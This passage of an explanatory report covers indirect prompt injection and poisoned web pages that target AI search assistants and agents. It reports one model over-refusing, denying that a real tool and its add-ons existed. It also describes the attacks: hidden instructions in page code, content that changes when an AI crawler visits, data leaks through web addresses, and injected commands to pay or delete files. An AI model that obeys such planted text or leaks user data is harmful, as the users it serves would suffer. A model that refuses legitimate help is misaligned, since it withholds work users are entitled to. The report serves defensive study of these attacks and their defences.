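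Accurate sources can sometimes outweigh a false claim, but they protect less against an instruction, because a single page is enough if the model follows the instruction on it. That page can also be otherwise entirely accurate, like the article on Page F.

### Why a model can mistake a page for an order

An assistant's software combines the company's standing instructions, the developer's instructions, the user's question and the fetched pages into one stream of text, with markers showing where each part begins. But the model has only learned from examples to treat some parts as requests and others as reading material, so it can mistake one for the other. A well-built database avoids a similar weakness by receiving commands and data separately, so a customer's name can never run as a command, but a language model has no such separation.

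A model can't ignore every instruction it reads on the web. Recipes and installation guides consist mostly of instructions, and someone who asks how to install a program wants the model to use the instructions in the guide. The model has to determine whether an instruction is meant for the human reader and whether the user would want it carried out.

Filtering by domain reputation doesn't stop these instructions, because a commenter, advertiser or hacker can add one to a respected site in seconds. Fact-checking wouldn't catch them either, because an instruction is neither true nor false.

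### From slanted answers to unwanted actions

The mildest outcome of an injection is a slanted answer. In a 2026 scan of the public web, Google found businesses whose pages instruct AI assistants to promote them over competitors. Planted promotional text serves the same purpose, but it gives the model false evidence rather than instructions.

A slanted judgment can matter more when an AI system makes a decision, such as whether to approve an ad. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a scam ad for "military glasses" whose page contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the ad. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such attempts working on a real ad reviewer.

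A more serious outcome is a leak of private data. If an assistant has read the user's email, an instruction on a malicious page could make it send part of an email to the attacker inside a web address. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could leak data without the user clicking anything.

The worst outcomes involve agents that can act. Anthropic points out that an agent that controls a browser can fill in forms, click buttons and download files. An attacker who influences the agent can misuse all of these abilities. Unit 42 found pages that tried to start payments, and Google found some with commands to delete every file on the user's computer.

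The harm an instruction does depends on the assistant as well as the page. A chatbot that can only write text can't carry out an instruction to send money. Unit 42 grades injections from low to critical by what the attacker was trying to do, so an injection graded critical may never have worked.

### Pages that change depending on who reads them

Every visitor to Page F receives the hidden instructions, but browsers don't display them. A site can also send different pages to different visitors. A program that requests a page normally names itself in the request. Willison (2025) found in *Claude API* that Claude's page reader identifies itself as "Claude-User". Site owners can use this name to refuse it, but a malicious site can also use it to send people a clean article and Claude one with instructions. Concealing the name would probably not help for long, because a site can often recognise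 an AI company's servers by their network addresses.

A page can also change after it loads. Unit 42 describes scripts that wait before adding the instructions, so a scanner that finishes its check before then won't find them.

A filter can fail if it inspects a different version from the one the model reads:

| Version the filter inspects | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| The page as it appears on a screen | Text in the code that browsers don't display |
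| The code as it first arrives | Text that a script adds later |
| A copy sent to an ordinary browser | Text that the site sends only to AI crawlers |
| The copy collected for the search index | Text that appears only in a later live fetch |

The safest approach is to scan the exact text that goes to the model, which is easier with stored copies than with live pages. An operator could also fetch a page twice, identifying itself differently each time, and compare the results. But legitimate pages often differ between visits too, for example because their advertisements change.

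### How common injected instructions are

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 injected instructions on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page in 100,000. A few templates accounted for most cases. Some instructions were meant to disrupt AI systems or improve somebody's reputation, and others to protect a site's content or detect bots.

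About 70% of the instructions were in parts of the page that browsers don't display, such as comments in the code. A tool that dropped those parts before passing the page to the model would remove most of the known cases. It would miss text hidden only by the page's styling.

Most of these instructions would probably fail. In 5,200 experiments with 13 models, Khodayari and colleagues found that smaller models complied in up to 8% of cases when they received pages as plain text. Compliance was lower when the pages kept their structure, which helps the model identify where a piece of text came from. Converting a page to plain text can therefore make compliance more likely if it removes that structure but keeps the hidden text.

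Google's scan used Common Crawl, a public archive that adds 2–3 billion pages a month. Google searched it for phrases typical of prompt injection, had Gemini judge whether each suspicious passage fitted the rest of the page, then had people check the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless because they came from articles and research papers about prompt injection. A scan could easily flag Unit 42's report by mistake, since it quotes many injections and opens with a notice that AI agents should not follow them.

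The real injections were mostly pranks, attempts at promotion, requests to leave the site alone, and helpful guidance, such as requests to include extra context in summaries. One site tried to lure AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. Google found only a few attempts to steal data or destroy files, and these looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners.

The malicious group grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google published no totals, so the group may have started very small. The archive also leaves out most social media, where strangers can easily post text on well-known sites.

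Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. But Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tools, although people copying a popular prank would produce the same pattern. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten cases Forcepoint found on live sites.

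Unit 42 sounds more alarmed and considers injection "actively weaponized". Its examples come from its own security monitoring, which is likely to find more malicious sites than a general archive, and its parent company sells protection against such sites. Its cases establish that some criminals are attempting injection, but they are weaker evidence that the attempts succeed.

If search picked pages at random, GPT-5.4 Thinking, at 74 pages per answer, would get a page with an injected instruction about once in 1,400 answers. But search doesn't pick at random, and an attacker can write a page for a particular question, so the risk could be much higher than this average for some subjects.

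### How often current models obey

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 details several injection tests. The model came out in September, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced an upgrade in November. The table shows how Fable 5.1 did in three kinds of work.

| Task | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Scenarios with a success, safeguards on |
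|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a web browser | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |
| Controlling a computer's screen | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Programming | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |

The browser test most closely resembles an assistant's work of reading web pages. The programming test is much harsher than ordinary use, because the security company Gray Swan trained an attacking program on the same 40 scenarios used in the test. Real attackers rarely know their target that well, and repeated attempts make attackers easier to catch.

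When a request seems to involve dangerous cybersecurity work, Fable 5.1's safeguards pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. All the successful attacks in the programming test went through Opus 4.8, as did 20 of the 29 in the browser test. In these two tests, a safeguard against misuse seems to have made the product more vulnerable to injection.

Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people write injections against leading models. Its benchmark covers 37 scenarios and contains 1,804 attacks from those competitions that worked on several models. Fable 5.1 failed in 0.1% of cases when the attacker had one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. With 15 attempts, the best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, failed in 9.2% of cases, and most of the others failed in 24–53% of cases.

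These rates depend heavily on the benchmark version. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* covered an early round, and The Decoder later reported that Opus 5 had a failure rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts. Anthropic's September figure for Opus 5 is 4.8%. Between those two Opus 5 figures, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report and started testing with its misuse filters on.

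OpenAI's figures come from different tests. According to Cross, GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. OpenAI describes the larger GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust" than GPT-5.6 Sol. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta and found that they report different tests, so the companies' own numbers are a poor basis for ranking them.

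Progress is easier to see within one company's models. VentureBeat reported that 78.6% of attacks on a computer's screen succeeded within 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. That percentage would match 11 of 14 scenarios, compared with 2 of 14 for Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the latest in that line as of September, says the model did as well as or better than Opus 5 on every injection test reported, though it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

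### One attempt and a hundred attempts

A low rate per attempt can hide a high rate after many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Opus 4.5, an older model, failed in 4.7% of cases after one attempt on Gray Swan's benchmark. The table compares the formula with the rates The Decoder reported.

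| Attempts | Predicted by the formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63% |

The formula predicts too many successes because the attempts aren't independent. Attacks succeed easily in some scenarios and almost never in others. This also happened in Fable 5.1's browser test. At a 2.64% success rate per attempt, ten independent attempts per scenario would have produced at least one success in about 26 of the 110 scenarios, but the 29 successes were concentrated in ten scenarios.

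An injection on a web page may reach many different people's assistants. If 100,000 assistants read the page and the injection worked on 0.1% of them, it would work about 100 times. In practice, most injections would probably fail on nearly every copy of a model, and a few would work on many.

With all safeguards on, Fable 5.1 resisted all 1,100 browser attack attempts, but that doesn't show its true failure rate is zero. If the attempts were independent, a model with a true failure rate of 0.27% would still get a perfect result about 5% of the time. Anthropic had also developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, so the test is better evidence about known attacks than about ones designed to beat the new safeguards. The Decoder's suggestion, based on a similar perfect result, that Opus 5 may have solved injection in browsers therefore seems premature.

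### Training models to rank their instructions

AI companies train models to prioritise instructions by source. The company's rules come first, followed by the developer's and the user's, and text from a web page has no authority of its own. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft also uses a technique called spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it more easily.

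Training requires a supply of good attacks. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI trained through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. OpenAI built it partly because its latest models already scored at the top of the usual robustness tests, so those tests could no longer reveal the models' weaknesses.

The model learns the priority order, so it can still misjudge unfamiliar cases. The security company Penligent cites OpenAI's guidance from March 2026 that the most effective attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the tricks swindlers use on people. An instruction that looks like a normal step in the user's task is harder to reject than a crude order to ignore all the rules.

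### Scanning fetched text

A separate classifier can inspect each page before the main model acts on it. Anthropic uses such classifiers in many of its products. In the programming test, they reduced the share of successful attempts against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%. But with 200 attempts per scenario, the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, so an attacker who kept trying did nearly as well as before.

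The quality of the classifier matters a lot. In older browser tests by Anthropic, the first set of safeguards only reduced the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 7.6%, while an improved set reduced it to 1.4%.

False alarms are a problem because injected pages are rare. Suppose a classifier catches every injection and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless pages. If one page in 100,000 is injected, it would flag about 100 harmless pages for each injected one. Many of those harmless pages would probably be articles about prompt injection, as in Google's first search, so people who want to learn about the problem would lose the most. Removing only the suspicious passage would do less damage than removing the whole page.

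### Limiting which addresses a model can open

Anthropic's page-reading tool opens only addresses already in the conversation, so it should refuse a new address that contains a stolen password. Willison tested this restriction in the Claude app and confirmed that Claude couldn't open addresses it had made up.

He also found gaps. The tool accepts any address in the user's message, but developers often paste emails or documents from strangers into that message. It also accepts addresses from pages Claude has already fetched, so a malicious page can supply its own links. Claude's choice among them may reveal information to the site's owner. Anthropic acknowledges that some risk remains and advises developers to use the tool only in trusted environments or with data that isn't sensitive.

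OpenAI's check works similarly, by comparing the exact address with an independent index of public ones. An address that was public before the conversation began is unlikely to contain a secret from it. The check is less useful for new pages and private links, which may be harmless but won't be in the index.

Both methods protect only against leaks through web addresses. An agent that can send email or submit forms could still leak data that way, and neither method prevents slanted answers.

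### Keeping private data and powers away from the model

A more dependable defence is to assume that some injections will succeed and limit what they can do. Stealing data this way requires three things, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send information out. Removing any one of them prevents the theft. For instance, one model could read the web and another the user's email, with neither having access to both.

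Microsoft's FIDES enforces this kind of limit with information flow control, which tracks where information came from and restricts where it can go. PYMNTS describes it as preventing injection deterministically, meaning by fixed rules rather than the model's judgment. Such rules can stop a web page from triggering a payment, but they can't easily stop it from slanting an answer, because the answer has to depend on what the page says.

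For agents that need these powers, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends human approval for payments, data exports and destructive actions. This works only if people read the requests, and someone who approves dozens a day may stop paying attention. Anthropic's "auto mode" instead uses a second classifier to block dangerous actions, so an attacker has to get past checks on both the incoming text and the agent's actions.

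These limits make an assistant less useful, since an agent that can't see a calendar or spend money can't book a trip. But the companies don't expect to eliminate injection. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that it may never be fully solved, The Decoder reported. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that it isn't the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on".

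### The hidden instructions in the good article

Filters that judge whole sites can't be relied on to stop Page F, so the best remedy is to remove the hidden text and keep the article. If the instructions are in a comment in the code, a tool that discards undisplayed text will remove them without interpreting them. If the page's styling hides them, the tool has to determine what a person would see, or a classifier has to recognise the passage as an instruction to the model.

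If the instructions reach a current model, it will probably ignore them, though the tests suggest that this varies a lot between models. A search assistant that has no private data and can only write text could at worst give a slanted answer. For an agent logged in to the user's bank, even a small chance that it obeys the page may be too high, so it should need separate permission before it moves any money.

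## How models weigh the pages they are given

When a bad page gets past the other filters, the model's own judgment is the last protection. Researchers have measured how well that judgment works by adding false pages to search results. Others have built systems that combine pages so that one bad page can't determine the answer.

### How often low-quality pages turn up

Search results include poor pages even when nobody is attacking. In *SafeSearch* (not Zhan and colleagues' paper of the same name), Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 write a plausible question for each of 1,000 fictional people and collected up to ten Google results per question. GPT-4.1 classified 380 of the 8,933 results (4.3%) as probable content farms, mainly because they were shallow, lacked credible sources or carried heavy advertising. The researchers don't report GPT-4.1's error rate, so the figure is rough.

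If each result independently had a 4.3% chance of being such a page, the chance of at least one among ten results would be

1 − (1 − 0.043)¹⁰ ≈ 36%

and among 50 results it would be about 89%.

The independence assumption is doubtful because content farms concentrate on subjects that attract many searchers. The 380 pages could have come from 380 of the 1,000 questions or from as few as 38. An assistant that collects 50 pages usually runs several related searches, which may return the same sites again. So 89% is probably too high for many questions and too low for a few.

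Dong and colleagues also tested whether search changes answers by putting 1,000 yes-or-no health questions to Qwen3-8B, a model small enough to run on a home computer, with and without Google results. The answer changed in 46 cases. In most of these, it became more favorable to a risky treatment, often after the model read anecdotal blogs. A changed answer isn't necessarily worse, though, and the researchers don't report how often the answer would have changed if they had simply asked again.

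### One bad page among real results

For their main test, Dong and colleagues generated 300 cases, 60 for each of five risks: advertising, bias, harmful advice, injected instructions and misinformation. Each case had a harmless question and a plan for one bad page. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the page, and the researchers added it after five real Google results. They counted an attack as successful if the page had its intended effect on the answer, such as making it recommend a particular product.

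The study tested each of 17 models in up to three kinds of agent. In the simplest, the software searches for the user's exact words and gives the model the results. In the second, the model decides whether to search and can do so up to three times. The third is a deep-research agent that splits the question into parts and reviews what it has found before answering.

With the simplest agent, the attack success rate averaged 63%, ranging from 18.4% for the best model to 90.5% for GPT-4.1-mini. When the models controlled their own searches, the average fell to 49%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate at 4.6%. Models that reason before answering generally did better than those that don't.

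Misinformation was the most effective risk. With the simplest agent, it succeeded in 73% of cases on average, compared with 55% for injected instructions. GPT-5 followed none of the injected instructions when it controlled its own searches, but it remained vulnerable to the other risks. Training against injected instructions probably helps less against a false statement that looks like ordinary evidence.

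GPT-4.1-mini's rate fell from 90.5% in the simplest agent to 57.4% in the deep-research agent. Most of that improvement seems to come from searching more. The researchers compared two agents that could stop early with versions that had to use every search available:

| GPT-4.1-mini's agent | 3 searches | 6 searches | 9 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model controls searches, may stop early | 74.6% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
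| Model controls searches, must use all | 49.9% | 43.7% | 36.7% |
| Deep research, may stop early | 63.2% | 58.3% | 57.0% |
| Deep research, must use all | 59.4% | 56.4% | 46.2% |

Raising the search limit didn't help the model that controlled its own searches until the researchers forced it to run the extra searches. But the test favours extra searching, because the bad page appears only in the first set of results and every later search returns clean pages. On the real web, the same editable page can come up in many related searches.

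The high rates also depend on how the researchers chose their cases. They generated 2,590 cases and kept only those in which the bad page misled Qwen3-8B and the harmful result didn't occur without it. The 90.5% therefore applies to pages already known to mislead a small model, and an average bad page would probably succeed less often.

Dong and colleagues ran these tests between September and November 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the Gemini 2.5 models tested.

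### Recognising a bad page and acting on it

Dong and colleagues found that warning the model that some pages may be unreliable had little effect. Filtering the results first with GPT-4.1-mini, which inspected each one and removed those it classified as unreliable, worked better and roughly halved the attack success rate.

The researchers call this a knowledge-action gap, because the same model can identify a bad source when that is its only task but may still rely on it when answering a question. The gap explains only part of the problem. When inspecting pages, GPT-4.1-mini caught 44.2% of the bad ones. If it had ignored all of those when answering, and they were no more or less persuasive than the rest, the attack success rate would have fallen from 90.5% to about 50%, with the remaining failures coming from bad pages it hadn't recognised.

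Asking the model to check its answer doesn't solve this either. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) had models grade the credibility of their own answers to questions about consumer technology. When an attack had succeeded, the models gave their answers an average of 0.61 out of 1, while a separate model that didn't know about the attack gave them 0.30. Users may also not notice the problem. In Dong and colleagues' tests, answers from agents that controlled their own searches scored slightly higher for apparent helpfulness when the bad page was present.

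In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of where the process fails. They recorded whether each agent saw a page promoting an invented brand, looked for independent evidence, and recommended the brand. With a standard prompt, agents that had seen such a page obtained independent evidence about the brand in about 2% of cases. A prompt warning about poisoned pages raised this to 17%.

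Agents that had accepted the brand usually changed their minds if they later found independent evidence. With the warning, this happened in 9 of 11 cases for the crudest pages and 8 of 12 for the more sophisticated ones. These samples are too small to compare, but the main weakness seems to be that agents rarely check. The researchers put more emphasis on agents' failure to correct themselves after checking.

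### Newer models

Bi and colleagues tested ten models, newer than the 17 Dong and colleagues tested, on 120 shopping questions with a searchable collection of 72,039 real pages. They added 770 false pages, five promoting each of 154 brands, in three versions. The first only made the claim, the second worked it into a natural-looking guide or review, and the third added apparent support such as ratings, certificates and test reports.

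The table shows how often four of the models recommended an invented brand after seeing a page about it. The second figure in each cell is the rate with the warning prompt.

| Model | Plain claim | Guide or review | Apparent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% → 17.2% | 38.6% → 19.6% | 51.6% → 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% → 33.3% | 47.6% → 49.2% | 46.8% → 42.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 37.5% → 10.9% | 32.3% → 24.2% | 35.9% → 18.8% |
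| GLM-4.7-Flash | 59.4% → 54.7% | 63.8% → 51.7% | 65.1% → 46.8% |

The warning helped Kimi K3 and Claude a lot but made little difference to GPT-5.6 Sol. Across the ten models, it also added 1.8 searches or page visits per question, gave the model about 25% more text to process, and made the answers slightly less useful. Letting a model reason before answering also helped, lowering the rate by 9 to 20 percentage points in the two models tested with and without reasoning.

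Chen and colleagues found much lower rates. They asked 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and replaced up to three of the top search results with false pages. Averaged over six kinds of attack, the rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, with GPT-5.4 mini at 0.8%.

The two studies define success differently, which may explain part of the gap between their results. Bi and colleagues count even a weak recommendation, such as calling a product "worth considering", and their figures cover only agents that had seen a false page. They also tested a different Claude model. A model's score in one test is therefore a poor guide to how it would do in the other. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released successors to most of these models.

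A model can also resist false pages by rejecting too much. Chen and colleagues asked models for help choosing add-ons for OpenClaw, a real AI assistant program. Given only genuine search results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no useful answer in any of ten cases, and in eight it denied that OpenClaw or a suitable add-on existed. GPT-5.4 mini answered all ten properly. When three false pages recommended an invented add-on, GPT-5.4 mini accepted it every time and gave the command to install it, while Claude refused every time.

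GPT-5.4 mini may have done so well on the main test because it relied mostly on what it had learned in training, averaging only 1.4 searches per case. Relying on training protects it when a false page contradicts facts it has learned, but helps little with new software that its training data doesn't cover.

### What makes a page convincing

Most of the early evidence comes from Wan, Wallace and Klein's *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024). They collected web passages on disputed questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. They then gave a model one passage for "yes" and one for "no" and told it to answer using only those. A passage's win rate is the share of these contests in which the model chose its side. For example, if a passage faced five opponents, with each pair shown in both orders, and the model sided with it in seven of the ten contests,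 its win rate would be 70%.

Relevance to the question mattered most. Adding the line "The following text is about the question" at the top, followed by the question, substantially raised a passage's win rate. Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral had little effect or lowered it. The models' own persuasiveness scores for the passages were a poor guide to their choices, as they hardly matched the win rates.

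The test used models such as GPT-4 and LLaMA-2. The researchers removed web addresses, so it couldn't measure the effect of a publisher's name. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) tested that effect by swapping only the publishers named on news stories. The swaps noticeably changed which stories the models selected. Most models preferred left-leaning and centrist outlets. Telling the models to avoid bias did little to reduce this preference and sometimes strengthened it.

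A preference for certain publishers could be useful if it matched the human credibility ratings, but a scammer can imitate an institution. In Chen and colleagues' tests, one page from a forged institution succeeded in 14% of cases on average, compared with 0.3% for hidden instructions. Newer models seem much better at resisting commands than false evidence. Gemini 3 Flash, for instance, followed hidden instructions in 2.3% of cases but accepted the same kind of hidden text in 18.2% when it was worded as fact.

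Agreement between pages has an even larger effect. Chen and colleagues found that one false page succeeded against Gemini 3 Flash in 39% of cases, two that appeared to come from different sources in 55%, and three in 77%. Repeating a single institution's page up to three times made almost no difference. But *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that repeating a claim from a less trusted kind of source can reverse a model's preference for a more trusted one. The two studies used different models and tasks, so repetition may matter in some situations and not in others.

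The effect of a page's position is just as inconsistent. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) reports that one plausible false article at the top of the results made accuracy fall sharply in six leading models, which searched little further and remained overconfident. But Chen and colleagues found no significant difference in how false pages affected Gemini 3 Flash when they were placed at the top, middle or bottom of the list.

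Even an accurate page can mislead a model. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) added true documents that answered a slightly different question. To give an invented example, a model asked who won a prize in 2019 might find a page that clearly states who won it in 2018. The added documents lowered search agents' accuracy by 5.9 percentage points on average and by as much as 17.3. Neither a credibility rating nor a fact check would remove them, because nothing in them is false.

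### Answering from each page separately

When a model reads all the pages together, one bad page can affect how it interprets the rest. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, a system that avoids this. The model answers the question once from each page alone, so a bad page can corrupt only its own answer, and the system then combines the answers.

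For multiple-choice questions, the system takes a vote. Suppose an attacker can plant c pages, which push the c lowest-ranked honest pages out of the results. The winning answer is guaranteed to stay the same if, among the remaining honest pages,

votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up > c

because each planted page can add only one vote to the runner-up.

Take ten pages, of which seven support answer A and three support answer B. Suppose the lowest-ranked pages all support A.

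| Planted pages | Honest votes left | Lead | Worst possible result | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 for A, 3 for B | 3 | 6 to 4 | yes |
| 2 | 5 for A, 3 for B | 2 | 5 to 5 | no |

If all the honest pages agree, the guarantee holds for up to four planted pages out of ten but fails with five. Within that limit, it holds whatever the planted pages contain, even if the attacker knows exactly how the system works.

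Free-text answers are harder to count because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" mean the same thing. One version of RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each page's answer, counts each keyword once per page, and discards the rare ones. The model then writes the final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the pages. If all ten pages give an answer, the standard settings for short answers keep any keyword that comes from at least two of them, so an attacker can get an invented name onto the list by planting two pages that use it.

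Xiang and colleagues tested this with ten pages, one of them planted. On RealtimeQA, a set of news questions, the small model Mistral 7B answered 69% correctly without the defence and 71% with the keyword version. When the planted page contained injected instructions, accuracy was 5% without the defence and 72% with it. The researchers could guarantee a correct answer for only 38% of the questions, because the guarantee has to cover the worst possible attack, which is stronger than the ones they tried.

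The quality of longer answers drops more, because a list of keywords loses much of what the pages contain. Mistral's score for writing short biographies fell from 78.4 to 64.8 out of 100 with the keyword version. Another version, which combines the model's predictions word by word, scored 71.2. In the speed tests, RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as an ordinary system.

### Keeping the largest set of pages that agree

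*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also starts with a separate answer from each page, but uses the answers to choose which pages the main model should read. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system then finds the largest group of pages whose answers don't contradict each other and gives only those pages to the main model. If two groups are the same size, it chooses the one with the higher-ranked pages. Because the main model reads the full text of the chosen pages, long answers lose less detail.

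If two of ten pages are planted, the eight honest pages form the largest group when they all agree and both planted pages contradict them. With a perfect contradiction checker, the system would keep exactly the honest pages as long as fewer than half of all the pages were planted.

Shen and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for an imperfect checker. If at most a fifth of the pages are planted and the checker's error rates are low enough, the chance that any planted page gets through shrinks exponentially as the number of pages grows. Two planted pages out of ten are within that limit, but the theorem applies only when the number of pages is "large enough", so it doesn't give a probability for ten.

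The theorem also requires low error rates. With eight honest pages, the checker must wrongly find a contradiction between two of them less than 6.25% of the time, and this limit falls as the number of honest pages rises. The checker the researchers used is about 91% accurate on a standard test. The remaining 9% includes every kind of error, so false contradictions may be rarer than that, but the theorem's conditions may well not hold in practice.

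The system still did well in experiments. The table shows results for GPT-4o mini with ten pages, one of which contained injected instructions. The first three columns show accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, and the last three show scores out of 100 for biographies.

| System | Questions, no attack | Bad page first | Bad page tenth | Biographies, no attack | Bad page first | Bad page tenth |
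|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

When there was no attack, ReliabilityRAG lowered scores by less than one point on either task. RobustRAG lowered them by about six percentage points on the questions and 20 points on the biographies.

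Comparing every possible group becomes too slow with many pages, because each added page doubles the number of groups. For 50 pages, Shen and colleagues instead draw two pages at random, have the model answer from them, and repeat this 20 times before comparing the answers. Higher-ranked pages are more likely to be drawn, because each page's weight is 90% of the one above it. The first page is about 175 times as likely as the fiftieth to be picked in any one draw. Across all 20 rounds, the model has only about a 2% chance of reading the fiftieth page.

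This makes it hard for an attacker to succeed from the bottom of the list, but also hard for the little-known specialist (Page D). It relies on the search ranking being a good guide to reliability, because a planted page that reaches the top gets more influence than an honest page below it.

### Copies, thin coverage and false majorities

Both guarantees hold only up to a certain number of planted pages, and one person can write several. Five posts like those Liu and colleagues bought for $14 would exceed either limit if they were among ten results. A system could count copied text only once, but an attacker can have a model reword each copy. Chen and colleagues recommend tracking where claims come from and checking whether sources are independent, which is harder than comparing their wording.

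Voting also works only if enough pages address the question. RobustRAG lets the model answer "I don't know" when a page is irrelevant, so ten results may produce only two or three votes. If the specialist's page is the only legitimate one that answers a question about a rare insect, one planted page can tie the vote and two can win it.

Honest pages can also share an error, since many may repeat the same outdated figure or copy one mistaken news report. The vote would then favour the error, and the system could discard the one page with the correction because it contradicts the rest. In RobustRAG's tests, a question counts as guaranteed only if the protected answer is correct. This can be checked only because the test questions come with known answers, which an assistant doesn't have.

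These methods work poorly for recommendations. Shen and colleagues assume that a planted page will lead to an answer that contradicts the honest ones. But a list that includes the invented restaurant Sol Azteca may not contradict any of the others, so the system would keep it. If the user asks for the single best restaurant and ten pages name ten different ones, every answer conflicts with every other. The largest consistent group is then a single page, and the tie-break selects whichever page ranks first.
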